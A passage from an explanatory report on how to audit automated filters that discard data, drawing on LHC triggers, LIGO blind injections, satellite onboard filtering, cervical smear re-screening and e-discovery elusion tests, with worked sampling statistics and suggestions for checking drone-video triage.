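When LIGO detected its first real gravitational wave, on 14 September 2015, one of the physicists' first questions was whether it was another test. The injection team had not been active, and a former member said so, but colleagues still asked to see the secret channel. They then checked dozens of other channels in case a disgruntled insider had faked the signal. They could do this because every actuator leaves a record. The physicists also reused the checklist from 2010, which Kanner and Weinstein credit for how calmly everyone worked.

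Biwer and colleagues wrote the following year that LIGO had no plans for more blind injections. LIGO still moves its mirrors to imitate signals from neutron stars, and did so continuously throughout its latest observing run, but the analysts now know which signals are planted. Known signals can still show that a program has stopped working, without making anyone doubt a real detection, but they can't show whether a tired analyst would believe what the program found.

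## Filters at the sensor: collider triggers and satellites that delete data

LIGO's physicists could explain the forgotten signal from 2007 because they had kept the recordings. The experiments at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a 27-kilometre ring near Geneva in which protons collide, delete almost all their data within seconds, so any check on what they delete has to be in place before the data arrive.

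CERN, the European laboratory that runs the collider, switched it off on 29 June 2026 and plans to start an upgraded version in 2030. So the latest figures come from the run that began in 2022.

### Two rounds of deletion

The protons travel in bunches, each of which circles the ring 11,245 times a second. When 2,544 pairs of bunches meet inside a detector on every turn, they cross 28.6 million times a second, and dozens of protons collide at each crossing. Physicists call the record of one crossing an event. At ATLAS, one of the two general-purpose experiments, an event takes up about 1.5 megabytes (Toffolin (2026), in *The ATLAS Trigger System*). Storing every event would take about 43 terabytes a second. In less than two hours, that would add up to the 290 petabytes that NGA held in the cloud.

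Physicists call their triage algorithm a trigger. Its first level is custom electronics that accept or reject each event within about four microseconds, using only coarse data from part of the detector. The second level is software, which at ATLAS runs on about 60,000 processor cores. It uses the full data and typically decides within 300 milliseconds. A buffer holds the event until then, and no copy of a rejected event is kept.

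CMS, the other general-purpose experiment, works the same way. Its first-level rate in the table comes from *Performance of heavy-flavour jet identification in the CMS high-level trigger* (2026), and its storage rate from the CMS Collaboration's *Enriching the physics program of the CMS experiment via data scouting* (2024).

| Events per second | ATLAS | CMS |
|---|---|---|
| Crossings with collisions | About 30 million | About 30 million |
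| Passed by the first level | About 100,000 | Up to 110,000 |
| Saved in full | About 3,000 | About 4,400 (2023) |
| Share not saved in full | 99.99% | 99.985% |

In 2023, CMS "parked" more than half of the events it saved in full, storing them unprocessed until computers were free. Parking retains raw data, but only for events that the trigger has already accepted.

### Events saved at random

Both experiments save some events whatever they contain. For this, CMS uses a "zero-bias" trigger, which requires only that two bunches have crossed.

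ATLAS has a cleverer version that, unlike a plain random choice, accounts for some bunches holding more protons than others. When the first level detects an energetic electron or photon, which happens more often in crowded crossings, the zero-bias trigger saves the event exactly one turn later, when the same two bunches meet again. The sample therefore reflects how crowded each crossing is, but the particle that set off the trigger doesn't affect what the saved event contains. ATLAS limits these events to about ten a second (*The ATLAS Trigger System for LHC Run 3 and Trigger performance* (2024)).

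Ten events a second is one in three million, so a kind of collision that happens once a second would appear in the sample about once in 35 days of continuous running. The sample is good for studying detector noise and ordinary collisions, but far too small to show how many rare collisions the trigger loses.

### Weighting a looser trigger

To see more of the rare events, physicists also run looser triggers and keep a fixed fraction of the events these accept. With a "prescale" of 1,000, the system keeps one in 1,000 events that satisfy the trigger. Physicists then weight the results, as CBP does with its random inspections. CMS had up to 400 first-level selection rules at the end of 2018, about 250 of them with prescales, according to the CMS Collaboration's *Performance of the CMS Level-1 trigger in proton-proton collisions* (2020). Physicists used the prescaled rules for tasks such as calibration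 and measuring how much the other rules missed.

The invented figures below show why the weights matter. Suppose the ordinary trigger passes only high-energy events, while looser triggers sample the rest.

| Energy | Share kept | Interesting events found | Weight | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 in 1,000 | 6 | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| Medium | 1 in 10 | 40 | 10 | 400 |
| High | All | 900 | 1 | 900 |
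| Total | | 946 | | 7,300 |

Without weights, the ordinary trigger seems to catch 900 of 946 interesting events, a recall of 95%. With weights, it catches 900 of 7,300, or 12%. But the 12% figure depends heavily on just six low-energy events. That count is consistent with a true number anywhere from about 2,200 to 13,100, so recall could be between 6% and 26%.

An event that satisfies two looser triggers has two chances of being kept. If the prescales are 1,000 and 10 and work independently, the probability of keeping the event is 1 − (0.999 × 0.9), or 0.1009, so its weight should be 9.9 instead of 10.

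ATLAS has used this method to test new trigger software. *Operation of the ATLAS trigger system in Run 2* (2020) describes periods of about an hour in which the experiment saved an extra 300 events a second, chosen by a mixture of strict, loose and random first-level triggers. That gave about a million events, each with its own weight. Before a new version of the second-level software went live, physicists ran it on these events and compared the results with those of an earlier version. The job used about 7,000 hours of processor time but finished in a day.

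ATLAS also saves an event if the second-level software crashes or runs out of time. It saved 411,878 such events in 2015 and 1,507 in 2018, when the experiment recorded 6.4 billion events for physics. Physicists later recovered more than 96% of those saved in each year from 2015 to 2018 by rerunning the trigger without the original limits or faults. The rule does not protect events that the software wrongly rejects while running normally.

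### Smaller records of more events

Another approach, which CMS calls "scouting", is to save less about each event. In 2023 CMS saved about 17,000 events a second this way, ten times as many as in its standard stream. It kept only the particles that the second-level software had identified, in records of less than 10 kilobytes each. This let CMS keep pairs of muons (heavy relatives of the electron) at much lower energies than its standard triggers allow. Without the raw data, nobody can correct the software's mistakes later. CMS therefore saves both the full and reduced versions of about 1% of scouting events, chosen at random, and compares them.

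Since 2024 CMS has also tested scouting at the first level, before any trigger decision. The records are about a ten-thousandth of the normal size and cover every crossing in one of every 15 turns of the beam. *Search for heavy long-lived charged particles with level-1 trigger scouting data* (CMS Collaboration, 2026) used them to look for heavy particles travelling at less than about half the speed of light, which CMS's muon triggers cannot select. At 30% of light speed, a particle takes about 33 nanoseconds to cross the three metres of the muon detector. Bunches cross every 25 nanoseconds, so the particle's traces fall into different events, but the trigger needs them all in one. The ordinary trigger therefore misses slow objects, much as NORAD's speed gate did. The search set upper limits on how often such particles occur and did not report a discovery.

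### Triggers for unusual events

In 2024 CMS began saving events simply because they looked unusual. It uses two programs, AXOL1TL and CICADA, based on autoencoders, which are neural networks that compress an event into a few numbers and then try to rebuild it. A network trained on ordinary events rebuilds unusual ones less accurately, so a large error marks an event as unusual. CMS trained both programs on its zero-bias sample. They selected more than four billion events that year, and the events that only they selected took up less than 1% of the first-level rate (Vami (2026), in *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment*).

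ATLAS followed with a program called GELATO. Giacalone (2026), in *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation*, reports that it ran at one event a second at the first level, against a target of 500 a second, and one event every ten seconds at the second level, against a target of ten a second.

These programs may find things that no physicist thought to look for, but they do not measure what the trigger misses. They select events by score, so nobody can reweight the results to represent all collisions. *Real-time Anomaly Detection at the L1 Trigger of CMS Experiment* (2024) also found that both CMS programs tended to select events with many particles, so a new particle that left only a few ordinary-looking traces could still go unnoticed. Physicists have not yet shown that the extra events contain anything new, and Vami describes the next step as a search for signatures that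 conventional triggers cannot select.

### Prefiring: how CMS measured events it had lost

In 2016 and 2017 a timing error made the CMS trigger lose events. Radiation had gradually made some of the detector's crystals less transparent, which shifted the timing of their signals. The trigger did not correct for the shift, so it began to assign some of the energy to the bunch crossing 25 nanoseconds before the right one.

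This did so much damage because CMS lets the first level accept at most one event in any three consecutive crossings, to keep its buffers from overflowing. If the trigger registered the energy one crossing too early, it accepted the previous crossing, and the limit then stopped it from accepting the one with the interesting collision. The second level usually rejected the earlier crossing too, because it found nothing of interest there. CMS calls this "prefiring".

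The standard efficiency check could not measure the size of the loss, an extreme case of verification bias. In that check, physicists take recorded events with two similar particles, one of which was enough to trigger the detector, and count how often the trigger also recognised the other. *Performance of the CMS muon trigger system in proton-proton collisions* (2021) explains that, with a similar fault in the muon trigger, CMS usually did not record the affected events, so those events could not lower the measured efficiency.

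The buffer rule also protected a few events, about 0.1% of a typical data set. If the trigger had accepted crossing −3, the rule blocked crossings −2 and −1, so a mistake at −1 could not make CMS lose the event at 0. CMS stores the trigger's data from the two crossings before and after every saved event, so physicists could count how often the trigger would have fired too early in these "unprefirable" events. The protected events are close to a random sample because the contents of crossing −3 are essentially unrelated to those of crossing 0.

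Suppose a data set has ten million events, of which 10,000 are protected. If 300 of the protected events fit a particular search, and the trigger would have fired early in 30 of them, prefiring removed about 10% of the events that fit the search from the unprotected data, with a 95% interval of roughly 7% to 14%. Dividing the unprotected count by 0.9 corrects the total but does not recover the lost events.

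The real losses varied widely. One of the worst-affected studies looked for Higgs bosons that decay into invisible particles, using events with two jets (sprays of particles). The loss was about 1% when the jets had a combined mass of 200 GeV (a unit of energy and mass) and up to 20% above 3,500 GeV. The loss reached 80% for high-energy signals in a few parts of the detector, according to *Performance of the CMS electromagnetic calorimeter in pp collisions* (2024).

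*Development of the CMS detector for the CERN LHC Run 3* (2023) puts the loss in any main data set at about 0.1%. That figure may be a mix-up, since the 2020 paper gives the same one for the share of protected events. If it is right, an audit of the overall miss rate would have made the fault look trivial, even though the fault was removing up to a fifth of the events most important to one search.

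CMS recognised the problem in early 2018, corrected the timing and kept adjusting it during the year, which made the losses negligible. The measurement worked because the buffer rule happened to protect some events, though CMS had not designed it as an audit, and because CMS had stored trigger data from the neighbouring crossings. A drone operator could prepare for similar faults by saving the software's scores with each clip.

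### Satellites that filter in orbit

Satellites, by contrast, delete data because their radio links are too slow to send everything. Φ-Sat-1, a small European Space Agency satellite launched in 2020, carried a neural network called CloudScout that labelled each image as cloudy or clear. The satellite discarded the cloudy ones (*Domain Adaptation for Satellite-Borne Hyperspectral Cloud Detection* (2023)).

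CloudScout had an accuracy of 92% and a false positive rate of 1%, according to *Efficient FPGA-accelerated Convolutional Neural Networks for Cloud Detection on CubeSats* (2025). A positive here is a cloudy image, so a false positive is a clear image that the satellite discards. If half of 1,000 images are cloudy and the 1% is a share of the clear ones, the network discards five clear images and sends down 75 cloudy ones. This balance is sensible because sending a cloudy image only wastes some bandwidth, while a discarded clear image can't be recovered.

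But these figures come from a test set that developers made from another satellite's images, not from what Φ-Sat-1 discarded in orbit. Misses may also cluster in certain places. The same paper reports a result in which cloud-detection accuracy rose from 90% to 94.4% after researchers left out images with snow and ice. If a network mistakes snow for cloud, it could repeatedly discard clear images of the same mountains. Checking this would require a random sample of the images labelled cloudy, and it is unclear whether Φ-Sat-1 ever sent one down.

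For its successor, Φsat-2, engineers used simulated images to develop software that spots anomalies at sea. The satellite's first real images differed so much from the simulated ones that the engineers put off judging whether the results were scientifically useful. *Onboard Marine Anomaly Detection on Φsat-2* (2026) describes a narrower test, in which they ran the software on a ground copy of the satellite's systems and compared its output with a reference version. The two disagreed on 6,560 of about 16.8 million pixels, or 0.04%. This shows that the engineers had transferred the program correctly, but both versions could miss the same objects. The software later ran in orbit on several images. Here too, it is unclear whether the satellite keeps a random sample of raw data.

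### One event in 250

NASA's Fermi satellite, which has observed gamma rays since 2008, does reserve such a sample. Most of the particles that reach its main telescope are not gamma rays, so an on-board filter removes many of these other particles. The telescope also sends down one in every 250 events that trigger it, regardless of the filter's result (*Extending the Galactic Cosmic Ray electron + positron spectrum* (2009)).

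In its first three years, the telescope read out 180 billion events and sent about 34 billion to the ground, according to *The Fermi Large Area Telescope On Orbit* (2012). The sample of one in every 250 events read out came to 720 million, about 2% of the events sent down. About 144 million events passed the final selection as gamma rays. If the on-board filter had wrongly rejected another 1% of that number, the sample would have contained about 5,800 of the lost gamma rays, enough for a precise estimate. The sample cannot reveal particles that never triggered the telescope.

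Engineers included it to diagnose faults, but it also supplied most of the electrons that researchers used when they extended a measurement of cosmic-ray electrons.

### A raw sample from military drones

A military drone or satellite that transmits only its detections could also send down a random sample of the data it discards, as Fermi does. It is unclear whether any such system in service does this.

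The amount of data would be modest. A hundred drones filming around the clock produce 288,000 half-minute clips a day, so a 1% sample comes to 24 hours of video. The rarity of targets is again the difficulty. At an elusion rate of 0.002%, the drones would miss about six targets a day, and the sample would include one of them roughly every 17 days.

Weighting the sample as the LHC does could improve this. Suppose 2,000 clips a day score just below the detection threshold. The drones could send half of those and one in 152 of the others, which adds up to the same 24 hours. If four of the six missed targets scored just below the threshold, the sample would include about two of them a day. Each of these would count as two in the estimate, and each target found among the other clips would count as 152. The drawback is that the drones would send slightly fewer low-scoring clips, which are probably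 where a target that the software doesn't recognise at all, like the Marines under the cardboard box, would be.

Drones also have an advantage over colliders and most satellites because they land. A slow radio link limits what a drone can send during the flight, but not what it can store. If its disk is large enough, the ground crew can copy the full recording afterwards and draw the sample from that. This won't work if someone wipes the disk first, as the P-8 crews did.

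## Cervical smears and court documents: sampling the rejected pile

Fermi's engineers chose to reserve a random sample of raw data, but federal rules require US medical laboratories to re-check at least a tenth of the cervical smears their staff read as normal. Lawyers who use software to search for evidence often sample the documents it rejects, and several US courts have prescribed how.

A cervical smear, or Pap test, is a slide of cells from the neck of the womb. A cytotechnologist, a technician trained to read these slides, usually does the triage by looking for cells that are cancerous or may become so. Slides with suspicious cells go to a supervisor, and the laboratory reports most of the others as negative without a second look.

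### Two duties to look again

The federal rule, *§ 493.1274 Standard*, requires a supervisor or an experienced cytotechnologist to review at least 10% of the cases that cytotechnologists read as negative. The laboratory must select cases at random from its whole caseload, but the selection must include patients with an above-average risk of cervical cancer. The reviewer must finish before the laboratory reports results for the selected cases, so a woman whose slide is selected benefits directly if the first reading was wrong.

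The other duty begins when a patient's current smear shows cancer or a high-grade lesion, a serious precancerous change. The laboratory must then re-examine all her negative smears from the previous five years that it still has. If it finds an error that affects her present care, it must tell her doctor and correct the report. This re-screening after an incident works only if the laboratory has kept the slides.

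Laboratories must also count the negative smears they reclassify each year, though this section does not require them to publish the count. Each person may examine at most 100 slides a day, over at least eight hours, an average of 4.8 minutes a slide at that limit.

### What a 10% sample can find

Suppose a laboratory reads 50,000 smears a year as negative and 100 of them are abnormal. A random 10% sample would contain about ten of these, and a reviewer who recognises four in five would find eight. The other 92 women would still receive a wrong result. The sample is more useful for estimating the error rate. Finding eight suggests that there are 80 recognisable misses among all the negatives, with a 95% interval of about 35 to 158.

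It is much less useful for judging individuals. If ten cytotechnologists share the work equally, the reviewer finds an average of 0.8 misses per person. There is a 45% chance that the reviewer finds no misses by a typical cytotechnologist, and a 20% chance for one who misses twice as many. The rule still requires the laboratory to compare each person's results with its overall figures. New York's standard, from the state's Wadsworth Center (2016), applies the 10% minimum to each cytotechnologist separately, which ensures that reviewers check everyone's work but does not make the counts larger.

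A laboratory can find many more misses by choosing slides from high-risk patients. Suppose 2,500 of the 50,000 slides come from such patients and contain half of the 100 misses. If the laboratory reviews all of these and another 2,500 drawn at random from the rest, it finds about 42 misses instead of eight, for the same amount of work. The Illinois General Assembly's *Administrative Code* allows roughly this mixture, since up to half of the 10% may be slides that the laboratory has already double-screened because the patient was at high risk.

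To estimate the error rate from this mixture, the laboratory has to weight its finds, as CBP does with its random inspections. Each of the 40 high-risk finds counts once and each of the other two counts 19 times, which gives 78 recognisable misses. The federal rule does not fix the proportions of the mixture, so two laboratories' reclassification counts may not be comparable.

Laboratories also disagree about who is at high risk. In a College of American Pathologists survey, *Practice Patterns Regarding Quality Assurance Measures in Gynecologic Cytology* (2025), 78.5% of 492 laboratories counted patients with an untreated abnormal smear in the previous year as high risk, but only 67.3% counted those with a recent abnormal biopsy.

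### A minute for every slide

According to *Technological advances*, a review of the Welsh screening programme, by 1999 all laboratories in Wales and 96% of those in England were instead giving every negative slide a quick second look. The recommended time was 60 seconds. At least two Welsh laboratories planted known positives among the slides to see whether reviewers noticed them.

For 1,000 negative slides, reviewing 10% at 4.8 minutes each takes eight hours, and a one-minute quick look at every slide takes almost 17. If full-speed reviewers recognise four in five of the misses in their 10% sample, they find 8% of all misses. The quick look therefore finds more misses per hour if it catches more than about 17% of them. That seems a low threshold, since *False Negative Results in Cervical Cancer Screening* gives the recall of an ordinary reading as roughly 30% to 87%, although slides that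 somebody has already misread are probably harder than average. According to the Welsh review, studies had found the quick look as sensitive in preventing false negatives as the 10% check, which is a modest reason to prefer it.

McGill University's hospital laboratory in Montreal did the quick look before the ordinary reading, so no earlier verdict could influence the reviewer. *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* describes how staff glanced through 51,792 routine smears over 16 months, spending 45 to 90 seconds on each, or a total of 650 to 1,300 hours. Smears from high-risk clinics skipped this step because a pathologist always reviewed them. The laboratory used the results to estimate its cytotechnologists' recall. If the quick look picks out 50 slides that prove abnormal and the ordinary reading catches 45 of them, estimated recall is 90%. True recall is probably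 lower, because abnormalities spotted in a minute tend to be the obvious ones.

### Looking back from a cancer

Reviewers find far more errors per slide when they re-read negative smears from women who later had cervical cancer. In a Spanish study, *Poor Cervical Cancer Screening Attendance and False Negatives*, they judged 27.1% of these smears to be false negatives. Other studies report rates from 15% to 65%. In the invented laboratory, only one negative slide in 500 was a miss.

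The 27.1% covers only women who developed cancer, so it is not a miss rate for screening as a whole. The test may also have failed in some of the other cases because the doctor collected no abnormal cells. Rereading the slide cannot reveal that kind of failure, just as reviewing an image cannot reveal a truck that was outside the camera's view. *National Coverage Analysis (NCA) Proposed Decision Memo*, from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, quotes a failure rate of 28% to 41% for a single smear, which includes errors in both collecting and reading the cells.

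Reviewers who know that a woman had cancer will look harder than the first reader did. *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports* (Macios, Komerska and Nowakowski, 2023) describes a Polish audit that addressed this by mixing two other slides with each negative slide from the 42 months before a cancer diagnosis. Three pathologists read the whole set independently, and a verdict required at least two to agree.

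### Sampling every pile in a lawsuit

In a US lawsuit, each side must hand over documents relevant to the other's requests. A company may hold millions, so its lawyers often use technology-assisted review. Software ranks the documents, lawyers read the highest-ranked ones and mark each as relevant or not, and the software uses their decisions to rank the rest again. The lawyers stop when few relevant documents are turning up, and the documents left unread are the rejected pile.

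In an elusion test, lawyers read a random sample of the rejected pile to estimate how many relevant documents the whole pile contains. The test can be used with keyword searches as well as learning software. e-Discovery Team's *Elusion Random Sample Test Ordered Under Rule 26(g)* describes a case, City of Rockford, in which the judge required one for a plain keyword search and found the burden reasonable.

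A stricter design appears in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois. Maura Grossman, the court's special master and a specialist in such searches, wrote the protocol. It requires a sample of 500 documents marked relevant, 500 that a reviewer marked irrelevant, and 2,000 that the software excluded from review. An expert on the case reads all 3,000 in one mixed set, without knowing how a reviewer or the software had classified each one.

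The table uses invented counts for a collection of two million documents.

| Pile | Documents | Sampled | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked relevant | 100,000 | 500 | 450 | 90,000 |
| Marked irrelevant by a reviewer | 200,000 | 500 | 20 | 8,000 |
| Excluded by software | 1,700,000 | 2,000 | 10 | 8,500 |

Estimated recall is 90,000 ÷ (90,000 + 8,000 + 8,500), or 85%. An elusion test alone would have given 100,000 ÷ 108,500, or 92%, because it counts all 100,000 marked documents as correct and leaves out the second pile.

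The standard error of the estimated number of relevant documents in a pile is *N*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *N* is the size of the pile, *n* the sample size and *p* the share of the sample that is relevant. This is about 1,750 for the second pile and 2,680 for the third. For the two piles together, it is √(1,750² + 2,680²), or about 3,200, so with 95% confidence the review missed between 10,200 and 22,800 documents. Recall is therefore roughly 80% to 90%. The uncertainty in the first pile barely changes this range.

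The order describes a recall of 70% to 80% as consistent with a good review, but does not treat it as a pass mark. It also matters whether the missed documents are new and important or duplicates. If the review missed too many important documents, the lawyers must resume it and validate it again.

#### When relevant documents are rare

Critics of the elusion test object that a low elusion rate proves little when targets are rare, the same problem as in the drone example. Suppose the three piles hold 2,000, 98,000 and 1,900,000 documents, and the expert finds 450, one and two relevant documents in the samples. The elusion rate is only 0.1%, but 0.1% of 1.9 million is 1,900 relevant documents missed, more than the 1,800 the lawyers found. With another 196 in the second pile, recall is 46%.

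Blind sampling of every pile, the usual proposed solution, produces a recall figure instead of an elusion rate and exposes reviewers' mistakes, but relevant documents remain just as rare. Finding two in a sample of 2,000 is compatible with anywhere from 230 to 6,900 relevant documents in the third pile. Even if the estimates for the other two piles were exact, recall could be anywhere from 20% to 81%. Narrowing that range to about ten points either way would require a sample of about 24,000 documents, or 400 hours of reading at one minute each.

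ACEDS's *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation Part II* defends smaller samples with an example in which reviewers find three relevant documents in a sample of 1,078. This puts recall between 83% and 99%, which the article describes as more than adequate. That is reasonable for a pile of about 100,000 documents, but the example assumes that the reviewers make no mistakes.

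#### Documents that never reach the software

The Broiler Chicken protocol does not sample documents that lawyers may have already discarded for lacking certain keywords. It assumes that the collection they kept is adequate. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, recommend sampling the keyword rejects too. If the keywords, the software and the reviewers each have a recall of 70%, the whole process has a recall of 0.7³, or about 34%.

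Keyword searches can do much worse. Grossman and Cormack describe a 1985 study by Blair and Maron in which lawyers and paralegals searched documents about a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones, but they had found only 20%. Since 79% of the documents they retrieved were relevant, the searches would have looked good to anyone who checked only those documents.

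### Experts who disagree

An elusion test depends on the accuracy of the person reading the sample. Harbison, Grossman and colleagues, in *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project*, tested this in a lawsuit by a failed Irish insurer against its former auditors. The collection held more than 300 million documents, the reviewers were experienced barristers, and the testing alone cost about €3 million. For six categories of document, the researchers compared elusion tests of a commercial tool with a wider test that also counted documents the reviewers had marked wrongly and documents found by a rival tool.

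| Category | Recall, wider test | Elusion test, original reviewers | Elusion test, other reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 94% | 94% |
| 3 | 88% | 89% | 98% |
| 4 | 54% | 40% | 54% |
| 5 | 25% | 40% | 32% |
| 7 | 43% | 67% | 93% |
| 9 | 59% | 91% | 40% |

Most of the elusion tests overstated recall, and changing the reviewers moved the result by as much as 51 points. Harbison and colleagues attribute the overstatement partly to incentives, because every document a reviewer marks irrelevant raises the team's score. A seventh category was defined so vaguely that reviewers could justify rejecting almost everything, and its two elusion tests gave recall estimates of 98% and 100%. Grossman and Cormack, two of the paper's five authors, built the rival tool and so had an interest in the comparison, but the erratic elusion results do not depend on which tool was better.

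The barristers often disagreed sharply. In one batch late in a review, a barrister marked 97% of the documents relevant, while the rates of two colleagues working on the same category had fallen to 15% and 3%. Grossman and Cormack cite research, including a study of intelligence analysts, showing that when two equally competent teams judge the same documents, each accepts no more than about 70% of the documents the other calls relevant. A flawless review would therefore score only about 70% against another expert's judgment, which helps explain the figure in the chicken case.

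In *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery*, Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024) recommend building the blind judgments into the review instead of adding a test at the end. Reviewers who see the sampled documents during their ordinary work have less opportunity to judge them by a special standard.

### Courts and language models in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 a New Jersey judge applied the chicken protocol to Express Scripts, a defendant in litigation over insulin prices. According to eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* (2025), the company had wanted to exclude documents that had been through quality control from the sample. The judge ordered it to sample from the full collection, but accepted its target of 70% recall and did not set a stopping point in advance. ACEDS reports that the court in a case against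 Uber also rejected a plan to sample only the unread pile. In a *Joint Status Report* (2026) that July, the parties in a case involving the company Zelis were still arguing over how to validate a review.

Lawyers now also use language models to decide which documents are relevant. The law firm Redgrave tested one on about 45,000 documents from an opioid archive, in the comparison described in the first section. The table gives the results from *Results Are In*, an account by Keeling, one of the study's authors, on the website of the company that sells the tool.

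| | Language model | 24 reviewers with ranking software |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 88% | 64% |
| Precision | 29% | 39% |
| Elusion rate | 1% | 3% |
| Lawyers' time | 18 hours | 1,123 hours |

These elusion rates cover everything each method left out, including documents that reviewers had read and marked irrelevant.

The expert who set the standard found 73 relevant documents in a blind sample of 1,000, so the 95% intervals for recall are roughly 78% to 93% for the model and 53% to 74% for the reviewers. The expert then reviewed 151 documents that he had rejected and the model had accepted, this time with the model's reasons, and changed his mind on ten. Cameron, in *Gen AI TAR*, points out that he had therefore missed at least ten of 83 relevant documents, unless the model's reasons had misled him. Nobody tested whether such reasons could also have led him to reverse correct decisions. An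 auditor who wants to use a model's explanations should record a blind verdict first, as this expert did.

Official guidance lags behind. Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (2026) found no legal authority that declares generative AI reasonable for deciding relevance. The Law Gazette reports that a working group on disclosure rules in England is considering a best-practice guide on AI, and that the professional body ILTA has issued its own guidance.

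### Using these methods on intelligence data

Blind sampling of every pile would transfer easily to drone video, and the clips that analysts have dismissed may be the best place to start. Of the 50 clips with targets in the first section's example, the software passed 30 and rejected 20. If analysts overlooked six of the 30, the roughly 10,000 clips they dismissed would contain one target for every 14 hours of viewing, compared with one for every 417 hours in the software's rejected pile.

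The look-back duty would also transfer to any agency that has kept the data. After a confirmed attack, the agency could re-examine everything it had rejected from the same place over a set period, mixing in clips from quiet places so that reviewers could not guess which ones preceded an attack. A laboratory can usually confirm the disease with a biopsy, but an agency may never learn for certain what a suspicious truck was carrying.

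Both kinds of review rely on a stability that is harder to reproduce in sensor triage. A precancerous cell looks much the same from one year to the next, so a laboratory can pool several years of re-checks. Lawyers work with a fixed collection, so a document they missed in March is still there in June. Triage software such as Maven's can change within days, and a truck it misses can drive away before anyone reviews the error.

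Unlike cervical cells, smugglers and soldiers can study what a sensor misses and do more of it, so a recall figure from last year's audit may overstate this year's performance. People who write business documents may choose their words carefully, but most wrote them before anyone had trained software to search for them.

In a lawsuit, the adversary is the other side's lawyers, and their suspicion makes the audit stronger. Under the chicken protocol, they receive a table of the expert's decisions on all 3,000 documents and copies of any relevant, non-privileged documents the review missed. An intelligence agency normally runs both the filter and any check on it, but it could give the same kind of table to an inspector general cleared to see the clips.

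## What each check costs and which misses it can find

An inspector general who could see rejected clips would still have to decide which ones to open and how many hours to spend on them. The table compares what people did in the earlier cases.

| Case | Check | Share checked | Misses found | Main cost | Did anyone act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven | Test on prepared images | Not public | 40 in 100 tanks, if the published 60% is recall | Not public | No public response |
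| Nuclear-test monitoring | Analysts search for missed events | Unknown | 17% to 40% of events on reviewed lists | Analysts' time | Yes, added NET-VISA in 2018 |
| US cargo score | Examinations, some of them random | 4.13% of containers | 93.7% of threats found had no high-risk rating | Officers' time | Yes, new procedure in 2015 |
| 2023 balloons | Looser radar filter | Not public | Three objects, probably harmless | Fighter flights, $1.9 million in missiles | Yes, NORAD now checks hobbyists' tracks |
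| NSA phone records | Later searches of stored records | Under 300 starting identifiers in 2012 | Arguably one unknown suspect | Privacy; $100 million for the successor programme | Yes, NSA stopped in 2019 |
| LIGO, 2010 | Planted signal | One signal | Two programs missed it, a third ranked it too low | Six months of analysis | Yes, reused the checklist in 2015 |
| US airports, 2015 | Fake weapons | 70 attempts | 67 | Testers' time | Partly, reassigned the agency's acting head |
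| CMS trigger | Data from protected events | About 0.1% of a data set | Up to 20% of some events in one search | Storing extra trigger data | Yes, corrected the timing in 2018 |
| Cervical smears, Spain | Re-reading after a cancer | Earlier negative smears | 27.1% of them | Keeping slides | US rules require a corrected report if care is affected |
| Opioid documents | Blind expert sample | 1,000 of about 45,000 | 36% of relevant documents | Expert's time | An experiment, not a live case |

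How people choose the data to check matters more than how much of it they check. CMS could measure its losses from 0.1% of its events because those events were close to a random sample. CBP examined about 4% of containers, but officers had picked most of them, so although the score's recall was 6.3% among examined shipments, it could be as low as 0.3% among all arrivals.

Fixes also came faster when the people who found the fault controlled the software. CMS corrected its timing within a year of recognising the problem, while CBP changed its procedure more than two years after GAO published its criticism. In 2025, Ali and Alamneh were still recommending that the Vienna data centre use the pattern of missed events to improve how its software detects, times and labels signals.

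### Four kinds of miss

A check that works well for one kind of miss may be useless for another.

| Kind of miss | Random audit | Re-screening stored data | Planted targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak signal near the threshold | Slow | Good, with more sensitive software | Good, if testers plant faint targets |
| Target the software was never taught | Good, if reviewers recognise it | Good, once someone knows what to look for | Only if testers think of it |
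| Fault in software or settings | Good for large faults | Good, by comparing old and new settings | Good and quick |
| Deliberate concealment | Poor, because reviewers may be fooled too | Good after a tip | Only if testers copy the method |

Weak signals are the most common kind in the seismic record. *Prediction of the Kamchatka July 29, 2025, earthquake* (2026) describes signals below the stations' automatic detection thresholds that analysts had added by hand. A second program can find many such events, but it misses others. In the same work, waveform matching missed dozens of events already in the reviewed bulletin.

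The software had never been trained to detect targets like the Marines under the cardboard box. A person watching a random clip would probably have noticed a moving box, but such targets are so rare that someone might have to watch for weeks before seeing one. NORAD's speed gate was a setting, and an auditor could have exposed it in an afternoon by planting a single balloon track.

Concealed targets are the hardest misses to find because concealment can fool the auditor as well as the software. Officers who open a random container may not notice a false wall. For these misses, an archive helps most when analysts learn where to look from a tip, a defector or another sensor. The kinds of miss also overlap. For example, a nuclear test in a large cavity is concealed and produces a weak signal.

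### The price of one found miss

Finding one miss takes *t*/(*e* × *r*) analyst hours, where *t* is the viewing time per clip, *e* is the share of viewed clips that hold a target, and *r* is the share of those targets that the reviewer recognises. The next table applies this formula to the million rejected half-minute clips from the first section. It assumes that the reviewer recognises every target and that 15 of the 20 missed targets are among the 10,000 rejects that the software scored highest.

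| What analysts view | Clips per target | Hours per target |
|---|---|---|
| Clips the software passed | 333 | 2.8 |
| The 10,000 highest-scoring rejects | 667 | 5.6 |
| Rejects chosen at random | 50,000 | 417 |
| Rejects outside the top 10,000 | 198,000 | 1,650 |

Faster viewing can reduce the time needed to find each miss. *Detection of false negative Pap smears by rapid reviewing* (Arbyn and Schenck) pooled 14 studies of quick looks at negative smears. A quick look at every slide found 4.7 times as many additional abnormal smears as a full re-reading of a random tenth, and 7.9 times as many serious lesions. At the reading times in the previous section, the quick look takes about 11 hours per miss found, including a full second reading of each suspicious slide, while re-reading a random tenth takes about 21. For drone video, if a three-second glance caught half the targets, the time per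 miss found among random rejects would fall from 417 hours to 83.

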